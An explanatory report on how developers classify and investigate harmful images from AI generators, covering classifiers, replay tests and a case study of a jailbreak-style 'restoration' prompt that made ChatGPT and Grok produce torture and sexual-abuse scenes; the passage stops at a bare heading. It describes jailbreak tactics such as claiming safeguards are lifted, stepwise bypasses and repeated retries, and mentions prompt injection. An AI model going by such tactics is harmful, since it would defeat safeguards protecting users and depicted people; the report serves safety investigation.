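# Classifying and responding to harmful images from deployed AI image generators

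## What is a harmful output, and where in an image generator does it arise?

An AI image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written description (the prompt) or alters a photograph that the user supplies. Some generators are standalone products. Others are built into chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and outside companies add them to their own apps through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. People use them for things like birthday cards, product mock-ups, lesson materials and jokes about their friends. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (4 November 2026) reported 4 billion images a week across ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) gave a figure of a little over 3 billion.

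At that volume, even rare failures happen often. If one image in a million were harmful (a hypothetical rate), OpenAI's products alone would produce 4,000 harmful images a week.

A harmful output is an image that breaks the developer's content rules or the law, or that injures a viewer or a person depicted. The developer, the company that makes and offers the model, learns of such images from its own automatic checks and from reports. A report is any notice, from anyone, that the model made a harmful output. Someone at the company must then judge whether the image came from ordinary use, an accident or a deliberate effort to get past the safeguards. To judge this, they need to know what happened between the user typing the request and the image appearing.

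### From the request to the picture

OpenAI's documentation for developers uses the example of a request for a grey tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. When a user types such a request into a chatbot, it goes first to a chat model, the language model that carries on the conversation. The chat model's output determines whether the image generator is called, whether it makes a new picture or edits an earlier one, and what instruction it receives.

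The chat model also rewrites the prompt. In OpenAI's example, the rewritten version puts the scarf on the otter, describes both the cat and the otter as "cute and friendly", and adds a warm, heartwarming style. The user's prompt mentioned no style and didn't make clear which animal had the scarf. These changes are harmless, but the model rewrites every request that takes this route, so a detail in an image may come from words the user never saw. An investigator therefore has to read both the prompt the user typed and the one the generator received. OpenAI returns the rewritten prompt to developers along with the image, but whether it is still available when a complaint arrives depends on what the app's operator keeps.

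A request can also depend on earlier messages. In an example from OpenAI's documentation page *Image generation*, the user follows up on the cat-and-otter picture by asking only for a more realistic version. That message doesn't mention a cat or an otter, and a reviewer who sees only the last message of a long exchange can easily misjudge it. The developer also needs to know which route a reported request took, because apps can call the image model directly instead of going through a chat model.

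Harm can also arise from uploaded photographs. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes a generator that accepts images and transforms them. (A system card is a developer's description of a model's risks and safeguards.) An upload can include a real person's face and body, and the harm may come entirely from combining an ordinary holiday photo with a few bland words of instruction.

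Safeguards operate at several points along this path. For its 2025 generator, OpenAI (2025) described the chat model as the first line of defence, since it can refuse to start generation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a later arrangement, in which a language model checks the request against the content policy before anything reaches the generator. A separate monitor, which OpenAI trained to reason about pictures and text together, then examines whatever goes into the generator. When a user uploads a photo, the system analyses it together with the instruction to catch malicious edits. The monitor also examines the finished picture, and if it finds a violation, the user sees no image.

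All of these checks are live, meaning they can stop an image before the user sees it. Offline review happens afterwards, when software or staff examine stored prompts, images or account activity. OpenAI uses both live checks and offline review. For biological misuse, its system card describes using automated systems and human reviewers, and suspending some accounts that show a continuing pattern of misuse.

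The harmful element of a picture can come from the user's words, the user's photo, the rewriting of the prompt, or details the generator adds where the prompt leaves them open. In newer products, it can also come from the web. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that can use live web search results in making a picture. The picture reaches the user only if every later check misses the harmful element or the rules permit it.

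### Why the same prompt gives different pictures

Image generators work partly by chance. According to the *OpenAI 4o Image Generation Guide*, a third-party manual, OpenAI's 2025 model makes images in essentially the way a language model makes text, one piece after another. At each step, such a model computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Each pick changes the probabilities for later pieces, so two runs that differ early can produce quite different pictures. Many other generators use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in stages; different starting noise gives a different picture. The chat model's rewriting also varies by chance, and a web search may return different results from one day to the next.

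The same prompt can produce different images, so each prompt has some probability, *p*, of yielding a harmful one. If the developer runs the prompt *n* times, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no harmful image is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, five runs will all look clean about 95% of the time, and a hundred runs about 37% of the time. It takes roughly 300 runs to reduce the chance of missing the problem to 5%. An employee who closes a case after five clean runs has therefore learned almost nothing about whether the reported prompt can produce harmful images. Yet a 1% rate of harmful images is serious if a million people use similar prompts.

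OpenAI staff tested the thinking mode of Images 2.0 with 3,112 prompts written to provoke violations. They got so few violating images that they ran the same prompts again, up to 6,944 attempts, to have enough to measure. In a replay test, the developer similarly runs a single reported request many times to estimate how often it yields a harmful output. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the test matches the original conditions, including the model version, the uploaded photo and the earlier turns of the conversation.

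### The kinds of harm

OpenAI divides its safety tests for Images 2.5 into sexual content, hate, violence and gore, extremism, self-harm, political content, abuse and wrongdoing, plus a category for everything else. Other developers divide harmful content differently, but every scheme needs to define six kinds of harm.

Graphic violence is the detailed depiction of wounds, mutilation or corpses. Sexual content covers nudity and sexual acts between adults. A developer may allow some of either, such as some blood in a battle scene. Self-harm images show or encourage self-injury or suicide. Hate images demean people for their race, religion or a similar characteristic, or celebrate those who attack them.

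Intimate image abuse is the making or sharing of sexual or nude images, including synthetic ones, of a real person without their consent. The image alone does not show whether the person consented. OpenAI warns in the same card that, without safeguards, the greater realism of its newer models could allow more convincing sexual deepfakes of real people.

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) includes AI-generated material where the law says so. Nudity is a poor test for it. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* discusses detection systems that combine a nudity detector with an age estimator. These can miss abuse images in which the child's face is out of view or the nudity is not explicit. Images can also play a part in other forms of child exploitation. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* asks app makers to consider grooming, sexual extortion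 and the sexualisation of children, especially if their products accept uploads or edit images.

Some harmful images fit none of these headings. When OpenAI tested whether Images 2.0 could produce infographics that would help a novice make dangerous biological substances, a bioweapons expert judged a limited number of the results accurate enough to be potentially useful. Such images are dangerous because of the information they contain, even though they would not shock a viewer.

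Whether an image breaks the developer's rules, whether it is illegal, and whom it hurts are separate questions, though people who complain about an image often conflate them. Almost any combination of answers is possible. If a parent asks for a birthday card and gets a picture of a mutilated body, the image distresses the parent and very likely breaks the rules on gore, but in most places it is not a crime. A fake nude of a colleague hurts the colleague, who may never have used the product, rather than the user who made it. If the colleague is seventeen, the same image may legally be CSAM.

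Developers write their own rules, which can be stricter or looser than the law. OpenAI tests its safeguards against religious satire, which is lawful speech in many countries. A more permissive company might allow an edited photo that humiliates the person in it. So finding that an image "complies with policy" does not establish whether it injures anyone. OpenAI seems to have encountered this gap between policy and harm. It writes that, after studying how harms appear in actual use, it shifted its evaluations from matching images to a list of forbidden categories to assessing the risk of real harm.

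With CSAM the three answers usually agree, and the harm reaches the most people. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that possessing it is a crime in most of the world, that each viewing victimises the child again, and that heavy exposure endangers investigators' mental health. If the child is wholly invented, no real child is victimised, but reviewers are still exposed to the image.

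### Who reports, and what they know

The user who received the image is the best witness to the request. They can report the prompt, the time, the account and what they wanted. They cannot say how often the same thing happens to other users, and a user who was trying to obtain the image has a reason to call it an accident. Account history is of limited help because, as OpenAI acknowledges, some people it has banned for illegal activity return under new accounts.

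Only the person depicted in an image knows that the face is theirs, that they gave no consent, and how old they were in the source photo. But they may have found the picture on a website or in a group chat, and not know who made it, what prompt was used, or which company's product generated it. OpenAI attaches provenance data to its images and adds SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind, and either may show that a picture came from OpenAI's systems. Finding the person who made the picture is harder if it came through another company's app. OpenAI asks such apps to send a stable, privacy-preserving identifier for each end user, and without one it may be able to trace the request only to the app.

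Outside researchers can report how many harmful outputs they found and how they tested for them, often over hundreds of prompts. They usually choose prompts to find failures, so their rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. OpenAI gives the same warning about its own tests. Journalists may be the first to connect scattered cases and speak to the people harmed, though they may withhold prompts or names to protect a source. Employees can see logs and internal test results that outsiders cannot, but logs do not record what a user intended. Police and regulators can bring evidence from seized devices or other companies, but may be unable to share much of it. Any of these people may commit an offence just by saving a copy of suspected CSAM to send to the developer, so the developer should be able to act on a report that gives only a time, an account or a link.

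The harmful images that go unreported are at least as important as the ones that are reported. A user who asked for a prohibited image and got it has no reason to complain, and a victim who never sees the image can't report it. User complaints will therefore tend to over-represent harmful images that users got by accident. Developers have to search for the rest themselves, and with billions of images a week, software does most of the searching.

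### Classifiers and their errors

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, here harmful and harmless. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a typical one, which takes text or an image and returns an overall yes-or-no flag, plus a flag and a numerical score for each category of harm. Hash matching, the older technique for detecting CSAM, instead compares a file with digital fingerprints of material that investigators have already verified. A newly generated image usually has no fingerprint on file, so only a classifier has a chance of detecting it.

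Recall and precision measure how well a classifier works. Recall is the share of harmful items that it catches, and precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. A false positive is a harmless item that the classifier flags or blocks.

Imagine 10,000 images, of which 20 are harmful. The classifier flags 50, and 18 of those are among the harmful 20. Its recall is 18 out of 20, or 90%. Its precision is 18 out of 50, or 36%, and the other 32 flagged images are false positives. The developer could demand a higher score before the classifier flags anything. Perhaps it would then flag only 20 images, 15 of them harmful: precision rises to 75%, recall falls to 75%, and five harmful images get through where two did before. (OpenAI calculates recall in the same way for Images 2.0, whose checks together caught 658 of 685 violating images in one test.)

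A better classifier can raise precision without lowering recall. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its new CSAM classifier would flag 48% fewer user uploads than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive images, which would roughly double precision.

Precision is easy to misread because it also depends on how rare the harm is. If the classifier in the example, at its original setting, checks another 10,000 images of which only two are harmful, it will catch one or both and still flag about 32 harmless images. Its precision drops to around 5%, although the software hasn't changed. At the same error rate, a classifier checking 4 billion images a week would flag nearly 13 million harmless ones.

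## How can intended use, accident and deliberate elicitation be told apart?

When a report or an automatic check flags a harmful image, someone has to work out how it came about. The image alone rarely shows this, because a user who asks for a Halloween poster and a user who spends an evening getting past the safeguards can end up with much the same picture of a mutilated body. In the first case, the developer has to correct how the model handles ordinary requests. In the second, it has to close the gap in the safeguards and perhaps look into the account.

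Two questions about the request separate most cases: what did the user seek, and what did the system add?

### What the user sought and what the system added

The picture a user sought has to be inferred from their words and actions. The system added anything in the resulting picture that came from neither the user's words nor their uploads. These additions may come from the chat model's rewriting of the prompt, a web search or the generator.

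In intended use, the user asks for the kind of image the product was built and offered to make, and gets it. For example, a novelist asks for a wounded knight with some blood on his armour, which the rules allow, and gets one. The system fills in details the novelist didn't specify, such as the weather and the colour of the horse. Intended use can still produce a harmful image, because a company can build and offer a product that does something hurtful.

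Accidental generation occurs when the system produces harmful content that the user neither asked for nor tried to obtain. For example, a user asks for a butcher's window decorated for Halloween, and the system adds a realistic human corpse hanging among the hams.

In deliberate elicitation, the user designs a request to obtain prohibited content despite the safeguards. Security researchers call such a method a jailbreak. "Deliberate" refers to what the user was trying to get, not why they wanted it. A professional tester and a harasser might send the same request, and both would be engaging in deliberate elicitation. The difference between them matters later, when the company decides what to do about the account.

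It helps to apply the two questions to the harmful element rather than the whole picture. If a user asks for a zombie film poster with a little blood and gets a photorealistic dismembered body, the user wanted the blood but not the dismemberment, which the system added. An investigator who notes only that "the user asked for gore" will misclassify the accident.

### What the three categories leave out

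In a plain prohibited request, the user openly asks for content that the developer's rules forbid, without trying to get round the safeguards, and the safeguards let it through. In early 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, uploaded photographs of real people and asked for the clothes to be removed. An article from the University of Oxford calls the mechanism "extremely straightforward". These were plain prohibited requests if the developer's rules forbade the resulting images.

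Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026) reports that Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in one round of tests by reporters. Five days later it did so for 29 of 43, even though the reporters had said that the people in the pictures did not consent. A user who says this is not disguising the request, so calling it a jailbreak would overstate both the user's skill and the product's defences.

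The three categories also assume that the user wrote the whole request, which isn't always true. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in a web page or picture, and a model that reads it may follow the instruction as if it came from the user. A company that builds an app on someone else's model can add standing instructions that its customers never see. A prankster can post a prompt that they know produces something vile, present it as a harmless joke, and wait for others to paste it.

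In all of these cases, a third party planted the harm deliberately, but the user who received the picture got it by accident. One label cannot cover both people, so the developer should record the origin separately for each.

### A procedure for deciding

An investigator can take the following steps in order. The early steps prevent further harm and secure the evidence, and the investigator judges what the user wanted only after someone has read the full record.

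1. Could the image show the sexual abuse of a child? If there is any sign of it, staff stop, pass the case to the people whom the company has trained and authorised to deal with such material, and do not replay the request.
2. Which system made the image? Staff match the report to the logs by account and time, and note the chat model, the image model and the safeguards in force at that moment.
3. Did anyone other than the user supply part of the request? Uploads, web results, an app's standing instructions and prompts in circulation online can all carry someone else's words. If one of them introduced the harmful element, and the user didn't know, the user's case is an accident and the planter's is a separate one.
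4. Did the user ask for the harmful element? The investigator reads the full conversation with its earlier pictures and uploads, and then the rewritten prompt. If the element first appears in the rewritten prompt, the chat model added it. If it appears nowhere in the text, the uploads or the search results, the generator added it.
5. If the user did ask, did the rules allow it, and did the user try to get round the safeguards? A permitted request is intended use, and any harm it did is a reason to look again at the rules. A forbidden request made openly is a plain prohibited request. A forbidden request that the user disguised is deliberate elicitation.
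6. If the user did not ask, did they try for it all the same? Evidence includes earlier refusals, the way they reworded the request afterwards, false statements, claims about the safeguards, the number of attempts, and what they did when the image appeared. Clear signs of trying point to deliberate elicitation, and their absence points to an accident.
7. How often does the request produce the harm? The replay test estimates this. It measures the danger to other users, and provides only weak evidence of what this user wanted.

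Reviewers should be able to answer "undetermined" at any step. If they have to choose between accident and elicitation when the evidence is unclear, they will guess, and later readers of the file will mistake the guess for a finding.

Step 4 needs the full conversation because people can approach prohibited content gradually. For example, *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026), by Mindgard, a security company that tests AI systems, describes a way round OpenAI's safeguards that produced sexualised images of invented and real people. According to Malwarebytes, the testers reached this result through several steps. Mindgard found the bypass on 1 January 2026, told OpenAI on 28 January and published on 19 February.

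Even the full conversation may not show everything the system used to make an image. In *June 2026 (Theme: Through Time)* (2026), a gallery thread on OpenAI's user forum, a user pointed out that since 5 May ChatGPT had been better at using paying subscribers' past chats and saved memories, an effect the user had noticed after typing a very simple image prompt. Two people can therefore type the same prompt on the same day while the system works from different material. An investigator needs to know what the system retrieved as well as what the user typed.

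Rewording after a refusal is the evidence most likely to mislead, because safeguards sometimes block harmless requests and many innocent users try again. For example, a nurse might ask for a picture of a pressure sore for a training leaflet, get a refusal, and repeat the request with an explanation of the leaflet. She has added true information and still wants the same permitted picture. A user who keeps the forbidden content and conceals it better each time is trying to evade the safeguards. Investigators should therefore compare the successive versions to see what changed, because the number of refusals could be the same in both cases.

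It also matters why the system declined. In June 2026 a popular joke was to ask a chatbot to restore an old photo without attaching one. Android Authority's *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel* describes an attempt in which ChatGPT kept replying that there was no image. The writer falsely claimed to have attached one, which didn't work, and eventually found another way to get a picture. ChatGPT had declined because the photo was missing, and no safeguard was involved, even though the exchange shows a user who lied and persisted after several refusals.

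The same writer asked ChatGPT to explain the strange picture it had produced. It replied that the result was a "hallucinated scene" and, when pressed, agreed that it should have pointed out that there was nothing to restore. This explanation may well be right, but the model generated it in the same way as any other reply. Nothing guarantees that it matches what happened inside the system, so it does not belong in the file as evidence of the cause.

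### When there is only a screenshot

Many reports consist of one screenshot, often passed on by someone who did not take it. A bland request above a horrible picture looks like an accident, even if the user has cropped out ten earlier messages. The screenshot also leaves out the rewritten prompt, anything the system retrieved from memory, and usually the model version. Anyone with basic software can change the words in it.

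The words attached to an image may not be the user's. ChatGPT gives its images titles, and a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline quoted two, "Grim crime scene aftermath" and "abandoned in fear and restraint". The testers who obtained those images had not named a subject, but a hurried reviewer could mistake either title for their request.

The developer can sometimes recover the missing information by searching its logs for the visible text or a matching picture, or by looking for an invisible watermark, which may survive a screenshot when the original file's metadata does not. If the developer finds the conversation, the procedure continues from step 2. Otherwise the investigator can still judge how serious the picture is, but should record its origin as undetermined.

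Running the visible request again is worthwhile because, if the harm recurs, other users are at risk whatever this user intended. A harmless result is less informative, because the user may have left out part of the conversation, the harm may be rare, or the company may have since changed the model.

### The replay test

If 6 of the 300 runs in a replay test produce a harmful image, the estimated rate is 2%. Because chance affects the count, the estimate needs a range, and the 95% confidence interval is about 0.7% to 4.3%. If people make the request a million times, the best estimate is 20,000 harmful images, but anything between about 7,000 and 43,000 is plausible.

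If a test produces no harmful images, the estimated rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. After 300 runs without a harmful image, the 95% upper bound, which is the highest rate still reasonably compatible with the result, is about 1%. (Setting the chance of 300 clean runs, (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 0.0099.) At that rate, a million uses would produce about 10,000 harmful images.

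After *n* clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful images is roughly 3 divided by *n*. A bound of one in a thousand therefore takes 3,000 clean runs, and one in a million takes three million. For a product that makes billions of images a week, a replay test can reveal and measure a problem, but it can't show that a request is safe.

The arithmetic assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the reported case. Each run should start in a new conversation, or in an exact copy of the original one, because a picture from one run could otherwise influence the next. The model versions, uploads, settings and retrieved memories should match those in the reported case. The tester should also fix *n* in advance, because stopping at the first harmful image overstates the rate, and stopping after several harmless ones understates it.

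A person or a classifier then has to examine hundreds of pictures, and a classifier's errors affect the result. If a classifier with 90% recall finds nothing in 300 images, the upper bound on the rate of harmful images rises from about 1% to about 1.1%, because the classifier misses one harmful image in ten on average. With 50% recall, the bound would double to about 2%.

A developer can measure how often a request produces a harmful picture at two points. Running the request through the whole product shows how often such a picture reaches the user, and running it with the final check switched off shows how often the generator makes one. If the first rate is zero and the second is 30%, only the final check is keeping those pictures from users. Outsiders can normally test only the whole product.

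Replays can also compare two versions of a request. Say that the original wording gives no gore in 300 runs, while a version with one altered phrase gives 60 gory images in 300. The alteration is then what makes the difference, and whoever wrote it contributed a great deal to the result. The same method can test a repair, by running the same request before and after, but small samples are treacherous. The share of prompts that got sexualised images from Grok fell from 82% to 67% between the two rounds of reporters' tests. If nothing at all had changed, a gap that large would still appear by chance about one time in ten. (The reporters used many different prompts, so their tests were a survey of requests and not strictly a replay.)

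Even a low rate of harmful images gives little protection against someone who keeps trying. At 5% per attempt, a user has a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful image in 20 attempts, and about a 95% chance in 60. The number of attempts is therefore useful evidence in step 6, because a user who sent the same request 200 times and stopped when a gory image appeared probably wanted it, while one who got it on the first attempt may have been unlucky.

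### Why suspected CSAM must not be replayed

Replaying a request that produced CSAM means trying to make more of it. Making CSAM is a crime in many countries, whatever the tester's purpose, unless the law specifically permits it. If the image resembles a real child, each new version harms that child again. The test also exposes reviewers to the images. Running the request 300 times could produce dozens of illegal images to measure a rate the developer does not need, because one such image is already enough reason to act.

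The developer can still investigate without opening the picture by reading the prompt, the rewritten prompt and the scores that its checks recorded at the time. It can also disconnect the generator and run the text through the checks that come before generation to see whether they now block it.

Requests that name no subject are harder to deal with, because nobody knows in advance what they will produce. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, said in Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* that he suspected more time spent on one such prompt would turn up "worse stuff that will trigger police at your door". A developer that wants to replay an open-ended prompt should take legal advice first, have software screen every picture before a person sees it, and stop the test at the first sign of a sexualised child.

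### The altered restoration prompt, May to July 2026

Mindgard's prompt grew out of the missing-photo joke, which people enjoyed because the results were eerie. Android Authority traced the joke to a post on X by Kris Kashtanova and found ChatGPT's pictures weird and sometimes disgusting. Google's Gemini produced mostly strange but fairly harmless images, though one was so bad that the site declined to publish it. Mindgard dates its work on the prompt to early May, about a month before Android Authority's article, so the joke had probably been circulating for some time.

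According to Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, changing a word or two was enough to turn creepy pictures into scenes of torture, maiming and sexual abuse. The BBC saw some of the images, including one of a dead young woman covered in blood and another of a woman bound, gagged and frightened. All the people shown were invented adults. Jim Nightingale, the researcher who found the problem, said the images left him "shaken, and in tears".

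Mindgard reported its findings to OpenAI in May and received an automated reply. The researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they say the block was easy to get round. OpenAI took further action when the BBC contacted it in June, saying it had looked into the trend and added protections against such prompts. It also said it uses several layers of protection and combines automated systems with human review. Its rules forbid sexual violence and attempts to bypass its safeguards, and its published guidance for the model rules out extreme gore except in contexts such as news, history and art.

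Public accounts of the altered prompt differ in ways that affect its classification. Garraghan told the BBC that it was "a perfectly innocent-looking instruction", and the BBC called it simple but did not publish the wording. Anyone reading only that report would reasonably have concluded that ordinary users could produce these pictures by accident. In July, Mindgard wrote that it had not asked for the subject matter, but that the prompt did say the guardrails had been lifted and the model could generate without restriction. According to Malwarebytes, the prompt also relied on a false claim about the missing picture.

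These descriptions can all be true. A prompt can look innocent because it contains no violent or sexual request, and still include a statement whose only use is to weaken the safeguards. Mindgard's July account deserves the most weight because the company knows the prompt's wording. It also had little reason to invent the detail that the prompt announced the restrictions were gone, since that makes its finding less striking.

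The original joke and the altered version therefore belong in different categories. Someone who forgets to attach a photo they want restored has asked for something the product is meant to do, and someone who joins in the joke wants a surprise, perhaps a creepy one, but neither has asked for gore or tried to get it. If the result is merely eerie, there is no harmful output to classify, and the only fault is that the model didn't detect the missing photo. If the result is a mutilated body, it is accidental generation. The image that Android Authority withheld seems to be an example from Gemini, though one picture from a handful of attempts is almost no evidence of how often this happens.

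Mindgard's use of the altered version was deliberate elicitation. Mindgard changed the joke to find out whether prohibited content would appear, and it told the model that the limits no longer applied, which had no other purpose here. The testers never asked for violence or sexual abuse, but this was still elicitation because someone can seek prohibited content in general without choosing a particular kind.

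The objection has some force on the second question, which is what the system added. Mindgard removed the limits (or claimed to), and the system supplied every subject: the dead woman, the blood, the captive in the bare room. In most jailbreaks, the user wants a particular forbidden picture and the system provides it. So "deliberate elicitation" is the correct origin for this case, but a file that recorded only that would omit the most disturbing part, which is that the system supplied the subjects. Why it produced such scenes without being assigned a subject depends on its training and how it handles vague requests. How far OpenAI is responsible for the result is a separate question.

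The classification would also depend on the user. A teenager might find the altered prompt on social media, shared as a way to get funny pictures, and paste it without reading closely. For the teenager the result would be an accident, and the harm would come from whoever posted the prompt. The statement about lifted restrictions makes this innocent explanation harder to believe, but still possible. The origin therefore has to be assigned to each person's request rather than permanently to the prompt's text.

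#### The incomplete fix

The researchers told the BBC that, despite OpenAI's June safeguards, the prompt still produced concerning images after further small changes. Graphic Online's copy of the BBC report, *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, includes a redacted picture that Mindgard made after OpenAI said it had addressed the prompt. In mid-July Mindgard was still waiting for what it considered a satisfactory fix. OpenAI had also said it fixed the problem Mindgard found earlier with sexualised images of real people, but the researchers showed the BBC a new image they had made using a different approach.

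Mindgard suspected that OpenAI had added a simple classifier to catch the prompt without changing the model's underlying tendency. This fits the evidence, because a filter trained on one wording often misses similar ones, but Mindgard could test only the whole product, not the model on its own. The BBC understood that OpenAI was also introducing measures to discourage the model from generating images in response to the prompt, which sounds like more than a filter. OpenAI could settle this by running the original prompt and a range of altered versions with the final check switched off, both before and after the change.

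It is well established that the chatbot could produce the images. The BBC saw pictures and how the testers prompted the chatbot, and OpenAI responded by adding safeguards. But neither company has published a count of runs, so nobody outside them can say how often the altered prompt produced prohibited images or how far the June measures lowered the rate.

Rerunning the prompt today would not fill the gap, because it would test a different product. Reports named the chat model as GPT-5.4, which the BBC called the latest public version and InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026) called the second most recent. The pictures came from a separate image engine, most likely ChatGPT Images 2.0, which was already live when Axios' *Hands-on with ChatGPT's powerful new image engine* (2026) appeared on 22 April. Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026)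 reported that OpenAI launched the successor to Images 2.0, Images 2.5, on 8 September.

#### The same prompt on Grok

On 11 June Mindgard found that the prompt also worked on Grok. The next day it reported this to SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, and received an automated reply. It published its account on 14 July. Grok produced images of nude women and bloody body parts with little or no instruction. Mindgard considered these images unacceptable too, but thought they were more stylised, closer to horror films and glossy magazines, while ChatGPT's looked like leaked crime-scene photographs. Mindgard chose the images for this comparison and relied on its own impression of them.

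When reporters at Axios tried the prompt, Grok refused every time. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed and supplied a video of the prompt working the previous weekend. The two results are compatible. If the reporters had tried ten times, ten refusals would still have been consistent with a success rate of up to about 26%. SpaceXAI could also have changed something between the video and the reporters' tests. The company did not respond to Axios's request for comment.

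Grok's rules complicate the classification. SpaceXAI warns users in its terms that suggestive or coarse input may lead to sexual or violent responses. If the company permits nude pictures of invented adults, such a picture is not prohibited content and the prompt that produced it has not bypassed a safeguard, even though an identical picture from ChatGPT would break OpenAI's rules. But the warning covers this case poorly, because it concerns users who choose certain features or write suggestively, and Mindgard's prompt contained no explicit sexual request. A user who pasted the prompt into Grok out of curiosity could fairly say that the terms had not prepared them for the result.

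Mindgard makes its money from this kind of testing, and its July article lists the need for independent red-teaming (hiring people to attack a system to find its faults) among its main conclusions. The company benefits when results are alarming and when a vendor looks slow to respond. This is a reason to give less weight to its guesses about OpenAI's fix and its ranking of the two products, which no one else has checked. The basic finding has better support, since the BBC saw ChatGPT produce the material and Axios read the prompt.

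## Why do harmless requests sometimes produce graphic images?

The system has to fill in whatever a prompt leaves open, and in an accidental generation it adds something graphic. The cause may be an association the generator learned in training, a word with two meanings, the chat model's rewriting of the prompt, a missing or unclear input, or an edit that changes more than the user asked. Each cause needs a different fix, so an investigator who has classed a case as an accident still has to identify the cause.

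### Associations learned from training images

A generator learns from millions of captioned pictures. If many of the pictures of women are sexualised, it learns to associate women with sexualised pictures and can produce one when a prompt mentions a woman but nothing sexual. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes this fault in an early version of the model. A request for someone enjoying a picnic in a park could occasionally produce a suggestive picture. The fault affected images of both sexes but was more pronounced in images of women.

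Other associations work the same way. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) tests safeguards with 50 short phrases that contain no sexual words but reliably cause image models to produce nudity. In Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft engineer begs FTC to stop Copilot's offensive image generator*, an editor describes typing a neutral phrase for a Jewish manager into Microsoft's generator several times and getting antisemitic stereotypes, including a man with pointed ears and an evil grin.

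Experimental evidence also indicates that the pairing of pictures and captions can cause such results. In *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023) further trained an existing generator on a small set of deliberately mislabelled pictures. It then produced a hateful cartoon in response to a plain request for a photo of a cat. Learned associations can therefore produce harmful images, but more evidence is needed to show that they explain a particular report.

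An investigator can find which word in a harmless request leads to suggestive pictures by running versions that differ by one word, such as "a woman at a picnic" and "a man at a picnic". The developer can also search its training captions for the same wording and look at the matching pictures, which outsiders usually cannot do.

The obvious fix is to remove graphic pictures from the training data, but doing so can skew what else the model draws. OpenAI found that its broad filters for sexual imagery caught a disproportionate number of pictures of women, which biased the model against drawing women. For DALL·E 3, it loosened those filters and relied on narrower ones aimed at the most graphic material. This kept more pictures of women in the data, presumably including more mildly sexualised ones.

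Removing unsafe pictures from a generator's training data may also help users who write harmless prompts less than expected. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same generator several times, varying the share of unsafe pictures in its training data from zero to 9.6%. Each version made 10,000 images, 9,000 from prompts meant to provoke unsafe content and 1,000 from harmless prompts. The overall share of unsafe images rose from 16.6% to 26.4%, but the share from harmless prompts stayed at about 1% in every version.

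That result is only weak evidence against the association theory, even though accidents come from harmless prompts. The test used a thousand different harmless prompts with one picture each, so an association tied to a few phrases would barely move the average. One per cent of 1,000 is also only ten images, too few to reveal a small change. The experiment does give reason to doubt that a general clean-up of the training data will end accidents. A developer probably has to find the particular phrases that produce graphic images and correct those, for example by training the model further on suitable pictures for them.

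Other repairs leave the association in place and catch the images it produces. When OpenAI's classifier detected a sexualised picture from DALL·E 3, the system ran the prompt again and used the classifier's score to steer the new picture away from such content at each diffusion step. On prompts chosen to provoke the fault, the rate of sexualised pictures fell to 0.7%. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes a method that inspects the finished picture and changes the prompt only if the picture is unsafe. In its example, a request for a cute puppy produces a violent scene, so the system changes the request to a cute puppy playing in the park. Both methods work even when the cause is unknown, but they depend on a check that recognises the bad picture.

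### Words with two meanings

Someone who asks for "a shot of the bride and groom" wants a photograph, but a generator that interprets "shot" as a gunshot could produce an image of a shooting.

The evidence for this mechanism is indirect. OpenAI's testers deliberately prompted with harmless words for things that look like prohibited content, and found that this could produce prohibited images. OpenAI calls such words visual synonyms. People who mean the harmless thing may plausibly get gory images for the same reason, but this remains conjecture.

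OpenAI also showed that a word can affect parts of the picture it doesn't describe. When a prompt called the guitarist in a concert scene Asian, the violinist beside him tended to look Asian too, although the prompt didn't specify her ethnicity. In the same way, a prompt that mentions one wounded soldier might produce a picture of many wounded men.

An investigator can test for ambiguity with the same kind of comparison, replacing the suspect word with one that has a single meaning, such as replacing "shot" with "photograph". The chat model is well placed to fix the ambiguity because it has the rest of the conversation. It can rewrite the prompt with the likely meaning, or ask the user if the meaning is still unclear from context.

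### Details that the rewriting adds

OpenAI tuned ChatGPT to expand vague requests for DALL·E 3 with what it called "interesting details". During early testing, the rewriting sometimes added people to scenes that had none and gave human characteristics to things that weren't human. OpenAI acknowledges that rewriting can change a prompt's meaning.

This shows that rewriting a prompt can add things to a picture that the user didn't request. OpenAI's examples were not graphic, though, so the role of rewriting in producing gore is still a conjecture. It is unusually easy to check in a given case if the developer has kept the rewritten prompt. If that prompt contains an unrequested detail, such as bloodstains in a hospital corridor, the developer can send the user's own words straight to the generator and see whether the picture is still graphic.

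The fix belongs in the chat model's instructions or training, and the developer can add a check that compares the rewritten prompt with the user's original and rejects it if it adds violence or nudity. Changes to the rewriting need testing on a wide range of requests, because rewriting also corrects other faults. OpenAI used it to make the people in DALL·E 3's images more diverse, after finding that they were mostly white, young and female.

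### Missing or unclear input

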